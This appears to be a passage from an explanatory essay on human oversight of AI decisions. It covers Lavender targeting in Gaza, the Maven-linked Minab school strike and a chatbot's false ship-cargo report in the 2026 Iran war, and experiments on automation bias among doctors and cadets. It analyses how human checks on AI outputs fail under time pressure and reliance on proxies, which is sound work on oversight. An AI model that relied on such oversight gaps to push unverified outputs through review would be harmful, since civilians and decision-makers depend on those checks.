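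Romanchuk and Bondar explain how a vacuum arises by comparing G, the number of decisions per day that need approval, with H, the number a reviewer can properly verify. If a proper review takes an hour, someone working ten hours a day has an H of 10. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. As G rises, the reviewer has less time for each one. Once G exceeds H by some factor, which they call τ, the reviewer stops judging the decisions and relies on a proxy, such as a green tick from the automatic tests. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could approve 1,800 in ten hours, which is 180 times as many as someone could verify at an hour each.

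They expect the change at τ to be abrupt, but they present no experiment and do not estimate where τ lies. Their argument does not depend on its location, but it does require that such a point exists, that the machine can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, that a person must sign each decision, that the organisation values speed over depth, and that people are held responsible for single decisions while nobody is responsible for the whole batch.

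They think adding automatic checks doesn't help under these conditions, because hurried reviewers read the check results and spend even less time on the evidence. "Where's Daddy?" may have had a similar effect. Its alerts showed officers that a man had come home, but added no evidence about whether he was a fighter.

According to the officers, a strike on a man listed by Lavender fits the definition closely. The officer who approved it had the authority to do so, but had only 20 seconds and could not see how the system had produced the man's score. Lavender's developers may have understood how it worked, but they did not approve strikes and presumably knew nothing about the man. An analyst with a few hours could have read his file, but apparently no one was required to.

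On the IDF's account, there may be no vacuum, depending on how strictly one reads "capacity". The analyst examines the evidence, but the commander has the authority and must rely on what the analyst passes on. A very strict reading would find a vacuum there, and also whenever a commander acts on a scout's report, though few people think nobody is responsible in that case. The definition gives little help in choosing between readings, because it requires enough understanding "to warrant responsibility", and the original question was how much understanding that takes.

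The model also applies to only one decision at a time. Someone had already decided that 20 seconds per name was enough before any officer reviewed one. If Abraham's sources are right, the people who approved the wide use of Lavender had seen an error rate of about 10 percent and had more time to consider it than the officers had for each name. They had authority over the policy and knew enough to foresee roughly how many wrong names it would let through. The vacuum may therefore be limited to individual strikes and not extend to the policy that governed thousands of them.

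Ben Daniel (2026) similarly complains in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the law applies to each attack separately and so barely addresses the combined result of thousands. The essay is openly partisan, but this point does not depend on its politics.

### Whether a commander could have slowed the pace

Romanchuk and Bondar accept the objection that a commander who finds G too high can lower it. They list three options. The first is to limit the number of decisions to what people can verify, which gives up the speed that the machine was meant to provide. The second is to make someone answerable for whole batches of decisions. The third is to openly let the system decide and hold the organisation liable, which they concede leaves the vacuum in place for each decision. Their claim that a vacuum is unavoidable therefore applies only to organisations that reject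 the first two options.

Slowing down appears to have been feasible in Gaza. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days. An hour may be too little to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group, and spending a full ten-hour day on each name would have taken them more than a year. But reviews could have been much longer than 20 seconds without taking a day each.

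The officer who described the 20-second checks also reported handling dozens of targets a day. Checking fifty targets at that speed takes about 17 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, the officer had time for longer checks, so the shortage of human capacity that the model is based on does not by itself explain why they were so short. Another of Abraham's sources defended the short checks as a choice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in wartime one accepts the machine's margin of error.

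Delay would have carried a military risk, since fighters move and a man left alone one week may fire a rocket the next. But this was a weaker reason to hurry than the Patriot crew's fear of dying within the minute, because by the officers' own account the army was striking these men at home, away from any fighting. Maven, the American targeting system used in the 2026 war with Iran, involves the same trade-off between speed and checking.

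It is harder to determine who could have slowed the strikes. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

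If the account is accurate, the approval process was still slowing strikes at that point, and the head of government was pushing against it. By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014. It included targets of every kind, and it is not known how many came from Lavender.

Andersin concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and must take enough time to verify the targets the systems generate, a duty the laws of war also address. An individual officer could have followed that advice for a few names, at the risk of falling behind colleagues who did not. To make it the rule for everyone, a senior commander would have had to accept fewer strikes and defend that choice to the cabinet. Officers would also have needed the intelligence behind each name,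 because looking at a score for an hour instead of 20 seconds reveals nothing more about the man.

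## A school struck and a ship nearly boarded in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military database still listed the site as part of a naval base, and the Maven targeting system had reportedly recommended attacking it. That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo, but officials found the mistake in time.

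The school in Minab should have been easier for the people checking targets than the men on the Lavender lists, who moved around. It could also be hard to establish whether one of those men belonged to an armed group, whereas anyone with an internet connection could have looked up the school.

### How Maven turns records into targets

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to train software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts how Google withdrew in 2018 after protests and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and written reports on one screen. While the US military was planning for Iran, the system also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school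 was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. An agency is responsible for keeping each entry current. Specialists may enter a site years before any conflict, and it might not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike, according to a former defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

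An officer using Maven can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and the software helps with details such as fuel and weapons. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. The Decoder describes a larger role for Claude, reporting that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

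People make the formal decision. Staff nominate a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Target vetting, a further step that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional.

Suppose the database describes a building as a naval facility, but it is now a library. Maven could rank the building sensibly as a naval target, match it to a suitable missile and supply its exact coordinates. The missile would then hit a library, even though each step was correct given the record.

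### An old record and a lost note

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, but became separate from it between 2013 and 2016. Just Security, a law and policy website, lists the visible changes: a fence went up, the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The military's entry for the site stayed the same despite these changes and the school's years of online presence.

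In 2019 an American intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, according to InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a report by the journalist Katrina Manson. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached military commanders. Other people reviewed the site repeatedly in the following years without correcting the entry. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst told one other person, and that the targeting staff were using seven-year-old images.

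Images that old would date from about 2019, when the fence and sports field were already there, so an attentive reviewer might have spotted the school even in them.

Repeated reviews add little protection if every reviewer uses the same material. Suppose a single review catches 80 percent of wrong entries. If five reviewers each gathered fresh evidence, about one in 3,000 wrong entries would get past all of them. If all five looked at the same old photograph, the later reviewers would probably miss whatever the first had missed, and as many as one in five wrong entries could get through, each with five approvals.

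The Patriot crews had a similar problem: somebody in the organisation knew about the fault, but the people at the console did not.

### The decision to strike

The most detailed account of Maven's part in the strike comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, trusted these recommendations too much. With Maven, work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

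Bloomberg also reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the Pentagon programme behind such assessments. It began in 2022 and called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Nobody can test that claim, but finding this school did not require unusual skill. Reuters reported that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

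Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also contained more general warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

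If this is right, the commanders were like John, the man in the gym who ignored the sign above the button. The warnings were apparently about the age of the intelligence, and Cohen's account doesn't suggest that anyone told the commanders about a school. But someone who knows that records are years out of date should expect some to be wrong. That is enough for blame on the looser view of what a person must foresee, but whether it is enough for a criminal charge depends on the laws of war.

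The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, soon after the bombing of Iran had begun, while parents were hurrying to collect their children.

The Pentagon has not said who approved the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In October David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab. The other evidence supports his view. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

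Even if Petraeus is right, that is little evidence of good oversight. A person can make the final call by approving a target after reading "IRGC facility" on a screen, but only someone who looked at a photograph taken that week could have saved the school.

### What the investigators have released

A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts differ, and Iranian officials have said that more than 175 people died. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian object.

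The reports about Maven's recommendation, the overconfident staff and the missing specialists are less well supported because they come from anonymous people familiar with an inquiry whose findings are not public. Those people may have had reasons to emphasize the software's role or play it down.

The Pentagon has published no findings. Journalists learned within two weeks of the strike that a preliminary inquiry had blamed the United States. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer. Cooper then appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to investigate, who submitted a report in April.

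On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also said it was complex because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In June President Donald Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

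By July, Central Command had held the report for about three months. Cohen's sources said military leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The official blamed the delay on the need to further investigate failures that went back years.

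That month Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask why the site had stayed on the target list after an analyst raised concerns, and what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

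The secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible and may make further mistakes more likely. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned. The war was still going on, and other officers were approving targets without that information.

### What Maven added to the error

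Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for either missing the changes in the satellite images or failing to enter what they knew into the target database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake. Software that compares images pixel by pixel could have found the new walls, and a simple internet search could have found the school. Human reviewers who noticed an anomaly before a strike could normally ask for an image comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

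That article appeared in March, seven months before Petraeus spoke. Bloomberg's later account of Maven's recommendation does not refute it. People created the record and failed to correct it, and Maven then repeated the error in its recommendation. A former defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The military might therefore have struck the school without Maven.

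A slower process might also have missed the mistake. The entry went uncorrected through several human reviews in the years before the war, when nobody was rushing to produce 1,000 targets in a day. Speed probably mattered at the last stage, though. Three people familiar with the military's vetting told The Washington Post that the operation's pace and scale may have kept older targets from being rechecked. Staff who trusted Maven would also have had less reason to ask for a new check.

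Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies the military's current tasks can speed up such errors. His explanation fits the evidence from Minab better than the idea that a machine mistook a school for a base.

### Half an hour for each target

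The US and Israeli militaries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours. Finishing in one day would require about 63 reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift.

But many of the targets were known before that day. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said the two countries had spent thousands of hours identifying sites. Two reviewers working ten-hour days could have gone through 1,000 prepared targets in 25 days. The struck building had been a school for about ten years, so a check a month before the war would have been as good as one that morning.

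The case is harder to make for targets that planners add late. They added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and it is unclear whether the school was among them. The pace continued after the first day. The number of targets struck had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 6,500 hours. Nine reviewers working round the clock could have done that in 30 days, and nine is a small number for a military of this size.

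These figures assume that half an hour is enough and that the reviewers have something new to look at. Reading the database entry for half an hour would not have revealed the school, but a recent satellite image or a web search might have within minutes. Other sites need far more work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there with new images and other information, and Manson's sources said the work took more than a year.

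Trained reviewers may also be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a dying career field and said it was already hard to find people for the work in 2017. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The arithmetic supports this view for fixed sites that planners had chosen long before the war, but verifying targets found during the fighting might have slowed the strikes.

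### More checks by machine

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing a planned target before a strike is authorised.

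The public information seems particularly useful. If the software that proposes a target and the software that checks it both use the same outdated entry, the check will probably miss the error. The checking software could catch it by also using a map or the school's website.

More flags are less certain to help. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before Minab, and they could bypass the new ones for the same reason. A flag protects civilians only if someone has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead, and has the time and evidence to do so. The published descriptions of the new procedures do not make clear whether a flag now blocks approval.

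Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's official databases. Even if it correctly flags a building and an analyst removes that building from the day's list, the database entry will stay wrong until a person changes it. The next planner could then encounter the same error, much as happened after the analyst's note in 2019.

Lewis thought that whether anyone assessed the result afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. A military that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether the new checks are working. Central Command has made a poor start by restricting the Minab findings.

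### The Chinese ship

CNN made the second incident public in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring and immediately caused alarm. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

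Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains what led to the near-boarding. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the result in the usual format for an intelligence report, so readers had no obvious sign that the main claim came from a chatbot.

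The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

That last judgement is hard to assess. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was heading. Schuler attributes the discovery to unnamed officials and does not explain why they looked again. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the account depends on the four anonymous sources.

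This was in one respect a more straightforward AI failure than Minab, because the chatbot produced a false claim itself, while Maven passed on one that people had left in a database. But the analyst had a chance to check the chatbot's answer against the intelligence it drew on, and either did not or missed the error. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

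### Why officials caught one error and missed the other

Officials reviewing the ship report checked its source material and found that it did not support the claim. At Minab, however, the official database listed the site as military. To learn otherwise, a reviewer had to look for a newer image, search the internet or find a note in a tool that was not linked to the database.

The claims also differed in how surprising they were. A careful official told that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons would want to know how the analyst knew, but a planner would expect to find a naval facility beside an IRGC base. Petrov had doubted his computer because an attack with five missiles made no sense. The same test would not have exposed the error at Minab, because the wrong answer was believable.

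Officials could also give the ship their full attention because it was a single case. A mistake could have led to a confrontation with China, so senior people had a strong reason to look again. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on a day when commanders were trying to strike as many as possible, and no reviewer had a special reason to stop at it.

The ship case does not show that human checks usually work. The military discovered the mistake only after aircraft had taken off. If another false report had led to a quiet operation against an innocent ship, the people who ordered it might never have learned of the error, and CNN's sources could not have described it. In most known cases, somebody caught the mistake or the harm was too great to hide, so these cases are of little use in estimating how many errors get past human checks.

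In both cases, the reviewers needed separate evidence about the target and a reason to look for it. Knowing how the AI worked internally would not have helped them.

### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

Two incidents are too few to show whether Maven makes mistakes rarer or more common overall. Supporters of such systems argue that they make targeting more accurate. In an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia and found none. Civilian harm there increased after Maven arrived.

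The software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Manson's book *Project Maven*, which is Shabibi's source for the date. Its developers had already trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. By then the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, so the periods before and after the software arrived can be compared.

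This kind of comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from everything else that changed around the same time. Civilian deaths could rise because commanders ordered more strikes, loosened their rules or began to hit towns instead of remote camps. If, for example, 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before Maven was introduced and 60 strikes killed 24 afterwards, deaths would have more than doubled, but deaths per strike would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Even that fall could have come from better weapons or luck. The totals could also rise or fall because people on the ground recorded deaths more or less thoroughly.

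December 2017 is also only a rough dividing line, because the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven's algorithms. Some later strikes may not have used them, which would make any effect, good or bad, harder to detect. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt the claim that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but much weaker reason to think it caused the increase.

A 2019 incident in Syria suggests one way it could. US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, while most American surveillance was focused there. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died, and the third, whom Shabibi calls Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released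 the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But software that finds more vehicles gives commanders more of them to judge, often in a hurry, and some will have civilians inside. To find out whether this harms more civilians than a clearer picture saves, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not. The US military keeps even the number of Maven-assisted strikes classified.

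## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss an AI system's mistakes, while the cases from Gaza and Iran are a poor guide to this. In an experiment, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, usually because they planted the mistakes themselves. They can give the same faulty advice to dozens of doctors or cadets and count how many follow it.

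### How to score a reviewer

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overturning a correct one. If a score counted only the first kind of error, a reviewer who rejected every output would get full marks.

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half of these errors, leaving 10, but also overturns 5 percent of the 980 correct readings, which adds 49 new errors. The review raises the number of wrong readings from 20 to 59, even though colleagues would probably consider the reviewer careful for leaving 95 percent of the correct readings alone.

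The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors left after review | New errors from review | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

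*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This reviewer would correct as many readings as they spoil if the system were wrong about 9 percent of the time. With the better system, which is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors must overturn fewer than 10 of the 980 correct readings to improve the results. This gets harder as the AI improves, so a hospital's software upgrade could make a helpful reviewer harmful even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

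Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the first example the reviewer removes 10 errors and adds 49, so the review is still worthwhile if letting an error through is at least five times as bad as overturning a correct output. Many people would say that bombing the wrong house is more than five times as bad as leaving a militant alone for a week. But overturning a correct output can also kill people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

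The reviewer's options for handling a doubtful output also matter. If a radiologist ordered another scan instead of reversing the reading, the 49 new errors would become 49 extra scans, which take time and money but do less damage.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had prepared. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

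The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for a mammogram 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how well these radiologists would have done alone.

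A very experienced reader caught 45.5 percent of the system's errors and departed from 17.7 percent of its correct suggestions. The system was right on 70 percent of the 40 test cases. By the formula, adding a very experienced reader would have raised that to about 71 percent, and adding an inexperienced one would have lowered it to about 62. If the system had been right 98 percent of the time, a very experienced reader would have lowered accuracy to about 82 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, since two radiologists can put an image in neighbouring categories and still treat the patient the same way. But they suggest that, on the test cases, review by very experienced readers was slightly useful and review by inexperienced readers was harmful.

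Later studies have looked at other kinds of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the system failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the system and 39 percent with it. The readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as a sign that there was nothing to find. The experiment had few readers, and the researchers had chosen a set of examinations with unusually many system errors.

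*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans for bulges in the brain's arteries, and found that the AI's false alarms misled inexperienced readers more often than very experienced ones. Of the cases in which the AI marked a bulge that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent unremarkable without its help but only 23.3 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

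A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis gives a doctor more to weigh than a system that only reads an image, and its fluent prose may make a wrong answer sound reasonable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot.

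Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six patients, but ChatGPT's recommendation was altered for only three of them. If the faulty advice did not lower scores on the other three, the gap on the patients with altered recommendations was about 28 points.

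The course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial does not show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether using one made doctors less accurate overall. Doctors who receive good advice on most patients might do better overall than doctors who receive none, even if an occasional bad answer misleads them. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

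Doctors can also underuse good advice from an AI system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those with only the usual references scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or had asked the model poor questions, but did not test either explanation.

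Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding goal of oversight, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They draw on a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues. Medical Economics reports that synergy is hard to achieve when the AI is the stronger partner, and that adding a person to double-check it significantly lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason to expect this is that an AI that outperforms its reviewers makes few errors for them to catch and many correct decisions for them to overturn.

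### Cadets and officers

Results from tests with military tasks are less consistent. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

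Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had ten seconds or less to look at each aircraft, which they identified by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The main results come from the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to tell whether the advice was right.

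When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is about chance. Somebody who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer, so the gap may be due as much to skill at recognising aircraft as to good judgement about AI. The adjustment included practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

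The other half of the score, rejection of correct advice, is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 44 percent of all AI-advised trials for the cadets and 45 percent for the civilians. They counted a rejection whenever a participant failed to switch to the correct answer, which seems to include people who had already given it. The cadets had 516 trials with AI advice, of which about 258 would have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of the 258 trials needed no switch. On this estimate, the cadets needed the correct advice in about 59 trials and rejected it in roughly 30, or about half. The time limit may have made their first answers worse than during practice,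 in which case they rejected more.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and the habit would be sensible in an army that tests its systems properly. But in the experiment, the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the description gave the cadets no information about its accuracy.

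Officers may be more suspicious of AI when a strike could kill civilians. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will defer to machines without testing this.

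This is a fair criticism, and the result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically trust machines. But approving fewer strikes doesn't necessarily mean catching more mistakes. An officer who rejected one in five AI recommendations at random would also look averse to AI, but would still approve about four fifths of the bad ones. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest a similar problem, that people making decisions about lethal force may sometimes give an AI system's information no weight.

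The Israeli result also seems to contradict the testimony about Lavender, in which one officer described approving names after about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. Even if the reports were right, the two findings could both be true, because participants in an experiment have no superior waiting for more targets and no standing permission to skip the check. Kahn and colleagues also argue, in discussing their own results, that if an army instructs people through its procedures to trust a system more than it deserves, the resulting errors come from the command's decision and not from a bias in the person at the screen.

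### Loss of skill

Reviewers who can do a task themselves are more likely to notice when a machine does it badly. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. Direct evidence on AI is recent and comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In a 2025 study reviewed by Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared examinations performed without it in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study had no comparison group,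 and Sánchez notes that a change of season or of patients could also explain the drop.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases, so the software did not noticeably help or harm them. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first, so these doctors did not keep the improvement.

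The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians counted only growths of 5 millimetres or more. In a randomised trial, similar software improved detection most for adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors come to rely on the software mainly for very small growths, they could get worse at finding them without changing the Norwegian figures. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to judge any one of them well.

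Beginners might even benefit from learning with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better independent work, though it studied only six doctors. For now, loss of skill is a reasonable worry supported by one study, but a larger study found no sign of it. None of these studies lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's deeper concern about a generation of operators who had never done the work by hand.

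### Whether explanations help

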